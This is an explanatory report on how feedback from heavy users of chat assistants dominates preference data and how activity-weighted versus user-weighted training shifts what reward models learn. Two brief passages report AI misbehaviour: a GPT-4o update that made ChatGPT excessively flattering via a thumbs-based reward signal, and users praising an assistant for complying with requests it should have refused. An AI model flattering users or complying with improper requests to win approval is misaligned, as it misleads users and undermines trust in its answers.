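# Concentration of implicit feedback among heavy users of chat assistants

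## How chat assistants turn user behaviour into feedback

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. Developers make such a model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then adjust it so that its answers suit users. The second stage needs evidence of which answers people prefer. Much of that evidence comes from paid annotators who compare answers side by side, which is slow and expensive. Users also react constantly to the assistant's answers, and developers do not have to pay them to do so.

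Developers sort these reactions into two kinds. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a vote between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour after a response from which a developer infers approval or disapproval, such as requesting a new answer to the same prompt (a regeneration), editing the answer or rephrasing the question. A feedback event is one recorded instance of either kind on one response.

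Some people use a chat assistant for hours every day, while many others use one twice a month. If a developer collects every feedback event and counts them all equally (activity weighting), each person's influence is proportional to the number of events they produce. Under user weighting, each person counts equally, regardless of how much feedback they produce. How much this choice matters depends on heavy users' share of the feedback and whether they want something different from everyone else.

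### From a message to a training example

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a conversation that shows the whole path from user behaviour to feedback. It comes from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. The user asked for a 2,000-word essay on how political ideologies influence modern political thinking. The assistant wrote a little over 9,400 characters, perhaps 1,500 words, and the user replied, "i said 2000 + word".

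That message is a complaint, but a developer still has to convert it into a rating. A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so a second language model labels the messages. Jin and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the first request of a conversation and a later message, and had it pick one of four labels: a new request, a re-attempt with feedback, a re-attempt without feedback, or positive feedback. They list the essay complaint as a re-attempt with feedback.

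The label shows only that the user was dissatisfied with the first essay. The wording of the complaint also shows what to fix, so the researchers had a model revise unsatisfactory answers using the users' follow-up messages. They paired each revision with its original, marking the revision as preferred, and discarded revisions that an existing scoring model rated below the original.

A preference pair can enter training by two routes. The developer can train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score preferred answers above rejected ones, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. Or the developer can skip the separate model and use direct preference optimisation, as Jin and colleagues did. Leaving out the summary of each user's tastes that they also fed in, each pair contributes

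$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the average of this quantity up, so the model comes to favour $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ more than it did at the start. The average runs over pairs. A user who supplies forty pairs supplies forty of its terms.

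Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) used a cruder method in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, keeping the answers that users had praised and training models to imitate them. These methods all come from published research. The large developers reveal much less about their own, but one disclosure shows that user reactions can reach a commercial model. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it named a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the causes.

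### The categories and their blurred edges

Most work on follow-up messages uses a scheme from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which has four categories of negative feedback and one of positive feedback. They tried it on the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset collected from a website for comparing models. After they removed non-English and offensive material, 223 conversations remained. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

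| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Puts the same request again, often as if starting over | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | Objects and explains what to change | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | Objects and leaves it there | 13 |
| Praise | Thanks the assistant or confirms the answer | 9 |

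*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts the scheme unchanged but calls the cues implicit, because nobody asked for a rating and a developer has to extract one from running text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call them explicit, because the user says something outright about the answer. "Implicit" fits the distinction better, because someone who types "that's wrong" is trying to get a better answer and produces a rating only as a by-product.

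A heart is explicit feedback because the user taps it deliberately, but it doesn't necessarily mean the answer was good. In messaging apps, people also use hearts to be polite or because a message was sweet. Copying is even harder to interpret, because people copy text they intend to fix as well as text they like. In an experiment with 240 participants, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that 90.1% copied something at least once.

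Many follow-up turns contain no judgement of the assistant's response. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied what people do after their first request in writing sessions. Users revised what they wanted, explored the text, asked questions, adjusted the style and added new material. A request for a warmer tone might be a complaint about the draft or the next step in a plan the user had from the start.

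Even a clear complaint may concern only the person making it. A later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The researchers used a model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% was judged to apply. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of 165 sampled judgements. Roughly half of this feedback, then, expresses what one user wanted on one occasion. If a few people supply most of it, their particular wants will be over-represented unless somebody filters them out.

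### How common feedback is

A conversation that ends after one answer has no follow-up turn and so contains none of this feedback, which rules out most conversations. Of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept 334,319 with more than one user message, and their automatic method found feedback in 115,312 of those. The method is rough. On the hand-labelled sample, 58 of the 134 passages it flagged were correct (a precision of 0.43), and it found 58% of the cases people had marked.

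Jin and colleagues classified 27.07% of user messages in WildChat as opening requests, 40.40% as new requests, 26.51% as re-attempts with feedback, 4.77% as re-attempts without feedback, and 1.25% as positive. A little over a third of follow-up turns therefore carried usable criticism, and fewer than one in fifty carried praise. This imbalance makes sense because users can get a better answer by correcting the assistant, while satisfied users tend to close the window.

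Praise is rare, and it is also a less reliable sign of a good response than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read through these prompts, they found users praising the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused.

Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Jin and colleagues found that re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn. Some of that probably comes from their method, since their labeller compared each message with the conversation's first request, and nearly every message in a long conversation on one subject resembles a re-attempt. In one of their examples, a user inventing a fictional world asks what wearing a hood signifies there, then asks how the different social classes see it. They count the second message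 as a re-attempt with feedback, though it is at least as natural to read it as simply the user's next question.

Hand-labelling does not give a lower figure, however. Liu and colleagues marked every follow-up turn in 34 randomly drawn WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. The sample is tiny, and most of those 86 messages could come from a few long conversations. Their LMSYS figures (43 of 74 second messages, 24 of 25 from the fifth onward) warrant more caution, because they reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Still, feedback was more common in the later messages in both datasets. Automatic labelling at scale will miss much of this feedback. Their prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, found only 36% of what the human annotators had marked.

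### Why feedback can be more concentrated than use

The number of feedback events that one user produces in a month is a product of four things:

events = active days × conversations per active day × follow-up turns per conversation × feedback per follow-up turn

Suppose an assistant has 90 light users and 10 heavy users, with invented numbers for illustration. Each light user is active on 2 days, with one conversation per day and two follow-up turns per conversation, and 30% of those turns contain feedback. Each heavy user is active on 20 days, with three conversations per day and five follow-up turns per conversation, and half of those turns contain feedback.

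| Per month | Light user | Heavy user | Ratio | Share of the top 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 | 60 | 30 | 77% | 0.67 |
| Messages | 6 | 360 | 60 | 87% | 0.77 |
| Feedback events | 1.2 | 150 | 125 | 93% | 0.83 |

The last two columns show the usual measures of concentration. The top share is the fraction of all events that comes from the most active users, here the busiest tenth. The Gini coefficient covers all users and is the average gap in events between two users picked at random, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when a single person contributes everything. In the example, ten people account for 77% of conversations and 93% of feedback, so a developer who looked only at conversations would underestimate how concentrated the feedback is.

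Online activity usually follows a heavy-tailed distribution rather than splitting users into two distinct groups. Most values are small, and a few are so large that they make up much of the total. Wealth, unlike height, is distributed this way. Multiplying the four factors together can produce this shape. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose variance is the sum of the four variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. The spread therefore widens even when the factors are unrelated, and widens further when people who are high on one factor tend to be high on the others.

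People who use an assistant on more days also seem to use it more on each of those days, though not on every assistant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that Bing Copilot users who were active on more days held more conversations a day and sent more messages in each, but it did not find this among WildChat users. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers a hospital tool for searching patient records, which is very different from a consumer chatbot. The most intensive fifth of its users ran a median of 5.0 tasks per active day, against 2.0 for the rest, and were active on a median of 7 days, against 3. Multiplying these medians suggests, very roughly, that the intensive group ran nearly six times as many tasks overall, compared with two and a half times as many per active day. The link was still loose, as 12.1% of the intensive group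 used the tool on only one day.

The fourth factor is the least certain. If feedback becomes more frequent later in a conversation, and heavy users hold longer conversations, they should also give more feedback per follow-up turn. But they might also have learned to write prompts that work the first time, which would reduce it. Settling the question would require data on regenerations or edits by user decile (each tenth of users ranked by activity), which no large chat product appears to have published.

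There is limited evidence that only a minority of users regenerate responses. In the 240-person experiment, 16 participants (about 7%) produced all the regenerations, and 13 made edits. But the experiment covered a single sitting, in which any rare action looks concentrated. Over a month, more participants would have regenerated a response at least once. For now, the claim that regenerations and edits come mostly from heavy users is an inference from how unevenly people use assistants.

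### Whose conversations developers may train on

The developer's terms keep some heavy users' conversations out of the training data. The main consumer services train on conversations by default. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that users can opt out of this on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, but that Meta gives its US users no way to do so.

Work accounts are the big exception. OpenAI does not by default train on ChatGPT Enterprise, Business or Edu, on ChatGPT's versions for healthcare and teachers, or on data sent through its programming interface (API), according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also excludes Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and all API use, including use through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Google does not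 by default train on Gemini data from business-managed Workspace accounts, as BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reports.

Microsoft's published rules for the version of the Copilot app before August 2026 excluded organisational accounts, people who had not signed in, under-18s and everyone in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea.

A lawyer or analyst who spends the working day in a company account therefore contributes nothing unless the company agrees. Individual subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro, however, have data sharing on by default, as free users do, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable*. Anthropic's terms cover its free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, on those accounts. People who pay for a personal plan presumably use it a lot, so the exclusions reduce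 the number of heavy users in the data without removing them all. They also change the mix of heavy users, with fewer office workers and more enthusiasts and independent programmers. Opt-outs may change the mix further, but no developer seems to have published how many users opt out, or whether heavy users do so more often.

Users who opt out can still share many follow-up turns they had meant to keep out if they give explicit feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* likewise says that the company stores the whole conversation with a thumbs rating and may train on it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has turned off activity saving includes up to the last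 24 hours of chats.

Developers can also trim the data themselves. Before training, Jin and colleagues dropped WildChat users with fewer than three conversations, because they revealed too little about their preferences, and those with more than 100, because these accounts were often programs sending automatic prompts. Such a cap requires a record of which user sent each conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company removes the user ID from chats before using them. This helps protect privacy, but without a pseudonymous key in place of the email address, a developer cannot tell that 400 conversations came from one person and count that person only once.

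## How weighting by activity changes what a reward model learns

Even a developer who can tell which feedback events came from the same person will count that person once per event unless the training objective changes. A reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores predict the recorded choices, and the usual loss is a sum over events. If user $i$ supplies $n_i$ events, with an average loss of $\bar{\ell}_i$ per event, the total is

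$$L=\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell_{ij}=\sum_i n_i\,\bar{\ell}_i$$

Each user's average loss is multiplied by $n_i$, their number of events, in the training loss, so someone with 200 events has 200 times the influence of someone with one. User weighting removes the multiplier by dividing each user's total loss by $n_i$ before adding the totals. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) build this division into their training in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* and call it "one person, one voice".

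### A thousand users and two answers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 heavy users produce 200 events each and the other 980 produce one each, so 2% of users supply 4,000 of the 4,980 events, or about 80%. Each event is a choice between a longer and a shorter answer to the same request. Heavy users pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and light users pick it 40% of the time.

Suppose the most active 2% of users make 4,000 choices and pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while the other 98% make 980 choices and pick it 40% of the time. If every choice counts equally, the longer answer wins (4,000 × 0.7 + 980 × 0.4) / 4,980 = 64% of the time. If every user counts equally, it wins only 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 41% of the time, so the majority preference reverses.

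Reward models usually turn such percentages into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The loss for one event is $-\log\sigma(r(y^{+})-r(y^{-}))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $y^{+}$ is the answer the user chose. If the longer answer gets a share $p$ of the choices, the total loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the score difference equals $p$, which makes the difference $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Activity weighting therefore scores the longer answer 0.58 higher than the shorter one, while user weighting scores it 0.38 lower.

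Training the assistant on these scores can widen the gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, ideally, this training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{k r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $k$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the starting model wrote long and short answers equally often. With $k=1$, the trained model would write the longer answer 64% of the time under activity weighting and 41% under user weighting. With $k=5$, the figures would be 95% and 13%.

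### Why unequal activity is not enough

Write $\theta_i$ for user $i$'s preference, here the probability of picking the longer answer, and $E$ for an average over users. The activity-weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\theta_i}{\sum_i n_i}=\frac{E[n\theta]}{E[n]}=\frac{E[n]\,E[\theta]+\mathrm{Cov}(n,\theta)}{E[n]}$$

Subtracting the user-weighted average, $E[\theta]$, leaves the gap:

$$\theta_{\text{activity}}-\theta_{\text{user}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n,\theta)}{E[n]}$$

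In the example, the covariance is 1.17 and the mean number of events is 4.98. Their ratio is 0.235, which is the difference between 40.6% and 64.1%. If the heavy users had also picked the longer answer 40% of the time, both rules would have given 40%, even with 2% of users supplying 80% of the events. Unequal activity biases the average only when activity is correlated with preference.

Inequality does, however, amplify any difference there is. Since a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, the gap also equals

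$$\text{correlation}(n,\theta)\times\frac{\mathrm{SD}(n)}{E[n]}\times \mathrm{SD}(\theta)$$

In the example, the standard deviation of activity is 5.6 times its mean. If preferences had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation with activity of only 0.1, the gap would still be 11 points.

Inflation statistics have the same problem. A standard consumer price index weights households by their spending, so rich households count for more. In *Whose inflation?*, Ley (2005) expressed the gap between this index and one that counts households equally as expenditure inequality multiplied by a covariance. In *Democratic Aggregation*, Martin (2022) of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that the equal-household version of the main US index rose only about 0.08 percentage points a year faster from December 2002 to June 2021. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because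 Martin had to assume that all households in an area faced the same price changes for the same type of item.

Martin points out that the larger share of their budget that poorer households spend on food matters only if food prices rise unusually fast or slowly. Likewise, heavy users of an assistant can differ from light users in age, occupation and the subjects they ask about without changing what the reward model learns about length, as long as those differences are unrelated to how long people like their answers.

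### How few people the average rests on

Activity weighting also makes the average depend on fewer people. Suppose preferences vary independently from person to person with variance $\tau^2$. The activity-weighted average then has variance $\tau^2\sum n_i^2/(\sum n_i)^2$, while a plain average over $m$ people has variance $\tau^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of users:

$$m=\frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}=\frac{4{,}980^2}{800{,}980}\approx 31$$

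The weighted average is about as stable as an average over 31 equally active people. Each heavy user accounts for 4% of the total weight, so one heavy user's odd habit affects the average as much as a habit shared by 200 light users.

This instability shrinks as a product grows. The same pattern among 100 million users would give about 3 million effective users, enough for individual quirks to cancel out. The 23-point gap would remain, because it comes from a systematic difference between heavy and light users. Individual quirks would also still matter on specialised subjects that few people ask about.

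### What the prompt can separate

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, which protects it from part of the imbalance. Suppose all users have the same tastes and would pick the longer answer 70% of the time for a story and 40% of the time for a recipe, but heavy users ask only for stories and light users only for recipes. The totals are the same as before, but a model that sees the prompt can learn to score longer stories 0.85 higher than shorter ones and longer recipes 0.41 lower. These differences are correct for all users, and reweighting users doesn't change them.

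Now suppose all 1,000 users ask for the same recipe and the heavy users like longer recipes. Nothing in the model's input distinguishes the groups, so the model learns the same lead for everybody, 0.58 under activity weighting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, and proves that standard training averages over it. The resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. With two answers, the Borda count of each is the share of choices it wins.

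Halpern and colleagues define this probability for a randomly drawn annotator. A dataset of feedback events gives a different probability unless the developer reweights it, because heavy users produce 80% of the events.

In practice, tasks and tastes are harder to separate. The prompt usually includes the conversation so far, so a model may be able to recognise heavy users from their phrasing or the length of the thread. A flexible model could learn to write at length for people who write like heavy users, which would reduce the effect on light users.

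It is difficult to recover the groups from users' choices. If the longer answer wins 64% of the time, users might be split into two opposed camps, or they might all mildly prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that hidden types of annotator cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone. Halpern and colleagues describe simplified models in which two comparisons from each person are enough, provided the developer knows which two came from the same person. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 users gave only one comparison.

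Another solution is to model each person's preferences instead of one average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats. A model trained on the average favours directness and serves the minority badly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes learning a common set of features from everyone's choices, then fitting only the weight each person puts on them. Heavy users would still supply most of the data for the common features, and a user who gives feedback only once provides very little data for fitting their weights.

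### How heavy users affect prompts they never send

All of a reward model's scores depend on the same parameters, so fitting one kind of prompt can change its scores on another. In the example of stories and recipes, where everyone has the same tastes, a model with only one number for the value of length can't learn separate scores for the two. Under activity weighting, it learns a lead of 0.58 for long responses because 80% of the events concern stories, and recipes get longer although everybody prefers them short. Under user weighting, it learns a deficit of 0.38 for long responses, which suits recipes but makes stories too short.

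Real reward models are much more flexible than this, but Halpern and colleagues describe a more general failure. When a model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Comparisons that are more numerous, or whose answers differ more in their features, outweigh the rest in training. Researchers have since extended the result to richer models. The proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often.

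A large neural network has enough capacity to treat stories and recipes differently. It is more likely to make errors on prompts that are rare in its training data, because there it has to generalise from common ones. Those common prompts are likely to be about heavy users' favourite subjects, such as fiction in WildChat.

Removing repeated prompts does not limit how much one heavy user counts. LMArena runs a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and it limits how many votes it keeps on the most repeated 0.5% of prompts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), this removes around 10% of all votes. But if a visitor votes on 500 unusual prompts, all 500 votes are kept. Outside researchers cannot correct for this because the published votes do not identify voters, so *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats each vote as coming from a separate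 user.

### Caps and weights in between

A developer who can link events to users can also choose a weighting between these two extremes. One option is to give each user a total weight of $n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the user's number of events. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives activity weighting and $\alpha=0$ gives user weighting, while $\alpha=\tfrac12$ makes a person with 200 events count about 14 times as much as a person with one. Another option is to count each person's events only up to a cap. In the recommender-system paper *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiply each event by $1/\log(an+1)$, where $a$ is a tunable constant. Active users still count for more in total, but by a smaller margin than under activity weighting.

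Applied to the 1,000 users, these rules give the following results.

| Rule | Heavy users' share of the weight | Preference for the longer answer | Score difference | Effective number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity weighting | 80% | 64% | +0.58 | 31 |
| Logarithmic weights, $a=1$ | 35% | 50% | +0.02 | 154 |
| Square-root weights, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | 22% | 47% | −0.13 | 320 |
| Cap of 10 events per user | 17% | 45% | −0.20 | 467 |
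| User weighting | 2% | 41% | −0.38 | 1,000 |

The majority shifts in favor of longer answers once heavy users hold a third of the weight. A narrow majority is against longer answers when each user is capped at 24 events, but a narrow majority favors them when the cap is 25.

Advice on setting caps comes mostly from privacy research, because limiting what one person adds to a dataset also limits what the output can reveal about them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) suggests setting the cap at the median number of examples per user. Here the median is one, so the cap would give the same average as user weighting and discard 3,980 events. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), which concerns advertising statistics, explains that a low cap introduces bias by removing records, while a high cap requires more of the random noise that protects privacy. But removing heavy users' extra records introduces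 bias only if the goal is to count events.

User weighting also makes the average noisier. A single choice is weak evidence of a person's preference, since someone who usually prefers the shorter answer will still sometimes pick the longer one. Because 98% of the weight falls on users who made only one choice, the 4,980 events are only as informative as about 1,020 equally weighted ones. The standard error of the average is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 under activity weighting.

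That comparison assumes that everyone within a group has the same taste. If tastes within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error under activity weighting rises to 3.6 points, because the result depends heavily on which twenty people are the heavy users. Under user weighting it stays at 1.5. The two rules have equal standard errors when the standard deviation is about 8 points, so user weighting is noisier only when people within each group largely agree.

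Collecting feedback over too short a period causes a different problem, which Martin found in household spending. Few households buy a car in any given month, so a monthly index that weights households equally gives cars too little weight, even if all households buy them equally often in the long run. Suppose every user of an assistant produces one event a month from a quick question, plus nine more from a big project in one month out of ten. Projects supply 47% of all events but get only 9% of the weight if each user counts equally each month. A longer collection period would remove the distortion.

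None of these rules can give weight to someone who produces no feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a copied answer as the product of two factors, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user acted on it. A low $n_i$ might therefore mean that a person rarely uses the assistant, dislikes its answers or rarely copies anything, and dividing by $n_i$ treats all three cases the same way.

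### What tests of reweighting have found

No published experiment appears to have changed only the weighting of users in a chat assistant's reward model. Sana and colleagues came fairly close. They trained Llama models on 57,750 preference pairs from PRISM, a dataset that records which of its 1,394 raters gave each rating. In one version they divided the weight of each rater's events by $n_i$, then weighted the raters by their chance of selection for a panel matching the US population. An AI judge, using principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had helped write, chose this version over ordinary training 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

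The gain is small, and it combines the effects of equal counting and demographic weighting. A subset of 230 raters chosen to represent the US did better than the reweighted full dataset, even though the researchers did not divide by $n_i$ for the subset. The choice of raters seems to have mattered more here than how many events each one supplied.

A cleaner test comes from a deployed assistant, though it concerns suggested queries instead of answers. OPPO's Xiaobu, a phone assistant with over 150 million monthly users, shows people a few queries to tap when they open it. In *InitGen*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped users by activity and gave less weight to groups that clicked more often than average, which were generally the more active ones. The adjustment was mild. A group whose click rate was one percentage point above average got a weight of about 0.77 per event, and no group's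 weight could fall below 0.5.

When users were randomly assigned to the old or new version, the click rate was 5.7% higher with the new one (1.12% versus 1.06%). It rose by 9.0% among people who had historically clicked less than average and by 1.0% among the others, so the new version helped less responsive users without visibly hurting the rest. The new weights raised the overall click rate even though that rate counts every displayed suggestion equally, which gives frequent users more influence on it.

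Covington, Adams and Sargin had reported a similar result at YouTube in 2016. They wrote in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that generating a fixed number of training examples per user improved the system's live results, but they did not say by how much.

Results on public recommendation datasets are more mixed. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) compared the two extremes on three datasets with two kinds of model in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*. On Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, both models found more of the items people went on to choose when trained with user weighting. Activity weighting did better with one model on Amazon book reviews and with the other on Yelp, and the remaining two comparisons were close to ties. When they tuned $\alpha$ together with a weight for unpopular items, the best $\alpha$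 was strictly between 0 and 1 in four of the six cases.

They also tested whose data was most useful to other people. Adding heavy users with unusual tastes improved recommendations for a random sample of users more than adding any other group, partly because heavy users bring more data. But on Gowalla, adding heavy users with mainstream tastes helped less, even though they supplied slightly more interactions.

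These results carry over only partly to chat assistants. A recommender keeps a separate profile for each user, so it can learn from a heavy user which items go together without applying that person's tastes to everyone. A single reward model has no such profiles. Discarding heavy users' data could remove useful information about unusual tasks, while giving it full weight lets their tastes dominate.

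### Whether use or persons should count

Developers cannot use better data to decide which average to aim for. Price statisticians use both kinds. Martin notes that weighting by spending suits a measure of the whole economy, where each dollar counts equally, while weighting households equally suits a measure of people's experience, such as one used to adjust benefit payments. Researchers running medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment face the same choice, between the average patient and the average clinic. *Saturation in G* (2026) treats the choice as depending on which one the researchers want to know about.

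The argument for weighting feedback by activity is that the people who use an assistant most are the most affected by its quality. Someone who consults it 200 times a month receives 200 good or bad answers, and a developer who wants the next answer to be as good as possible should care most about the people likely to request it. Heavy users may also depend on the assistant for their work and know its faults better.

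The argument that benefit follows use supports weighting people by the number of answers they receive, whether or not they react to them. It doesn't justify counting feedback events, which can be more concentrated than use. In the earlier example of 100 users, the busiest tenth had 77% of the conversations but gave 93% of the feedback. Weighting by answers also assumes that every answer matters equally, but a person who asks one question a month may be asking about a diagnosis.

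The argument for weighting users equally is that people have an equal claim on a system that serves the public, however much they type. Activity also depends partly on how the assistant behaves. If long answers put some people off, they use the assistant less and produce less feedback, so activity weighting favours long answers even more. Weighting users equally slows this cycle but cannot stop it, because people who leave altogether stop producing feedback.

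A user's choice shows which answer they preferred, but not how much the difference mattered to them. A user with 200 events might care deeply about length or barely notice it, and neither $n_i$ nor its inverse measures that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that when users differ, the standard training methods can in the worst case leave average satisfaction far below what was achievable.

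## Bing Copilot: how heavy users differ from light users

Activity weighting changes what a reward model learns only if heavy users want something different from light users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides the most detailed published comparison of the two groups. It uses conversations from April to September 2024 with the English-language version of Bing Copilot, the free chat assistant in Microsoft's search engine.

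The researchers had no record of when anyone first used Copilot, so they dropped everyone who appeared in the data from January to March. Most of the remaining people were probably new. They then counted the days on which each person held a conversation. They drew about 250 people at random from those active on exactly one day, about 250 from those active on two days, and so on up to 49, with a last group for 50 or more. A simple random sample would have consisted mostly of people who tried Copilot once or twice. The final sample had 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. Light users in this study were active on 1 to 10 days, and heavy users on 26 or more.

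### How unequal activity was

The number of active days followed a power law with an exponential cutoff. Under a pure power law, the share of people active on $k$ days is proportional to $k^{-a}$, so doubling the number of days always divides the number of people by the same amount. The cutoff adds a second factor:

$$p(k)\propto k^{-a}\,e^{-k/c}$$

When $k$ is far below $c$, the second factor is close to 1 and the curve looks like a power law. Above $c$, it falls much faster. For example, with the invented values $a=2$ and $c=40$, about a quarter as many people are active on two days as on one, with or without the cutoff. Under the pure power law, a quarter as many people are active on 100 days as on 50, but with the cutoff, only 7% as many are.

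Some cutoff was inevitable, since nobody can be active on more than the 183 days in the period. Without a cutoff, a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has infinite variance. A growing product then keeps gaining users extreme enough to outweigh thousands of others, so the effective number of users behind an average grows more slowly than the user base. With an exponential cutoff, the variance is finite and the two grow in proportion. But the curve describes active days, and the 183-day limit doesn't cap how many messages someone sends in a day.

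Hicke and Tomlinson don't report the exponent or the share of conversations that came from the heaviest users. That share can't be calculated from their sample, because they chose it so that about half of the people in it are heavy users.

ChatGPT's usage figures provide some clues. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, cites OpenAI's year-end figures showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July of that year. That is about 26 each, or a rate of over 1,300 a year, which is more than four in five users sent in 2025. An average this far above what most users send is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution. The comparison is rough, though, because many of the 80% joined partway through the year or didn't use ChatGPT every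 week.

Data on individual people comes from donated chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues paid 300 people for theirs and found an average of 461 conversations each, with a standard deviation of 531. If every conversation counts equally, the effective number of users is about 129. The study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so these figures show inequality only among fairly heavy users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as OpenAI's, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, or about 162 each.

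### What heavy users ask for

Copilot's heavy users had more conversations a day, and longer ones. Hicke and Tomlinson publish these figures only relative to people active on a single day, but their totals give a rough idea of the difference in length. Conversations averaged 6.0 messages in a sample that over-represented heavy users, against 4.6 in a random sample from the same months. Heavy users also wrote longer sentences, which the researchers treated as a sign of more complex language.

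GPT-4o-mini sorted the conversations into thirty subjects. These are some of the largest differences between heavy and light users, along with one subject where they didn't differ.

| Subject | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 9.2% |
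| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% |

The share of conversations about professional writing was more than twice as large among heavy users as among light users, and the share about travel was less than half as large. The overall mixes were still similar. Across all thirty subjects, only about 15% of light users' conversations would have to change subject to match heavy users' mix.

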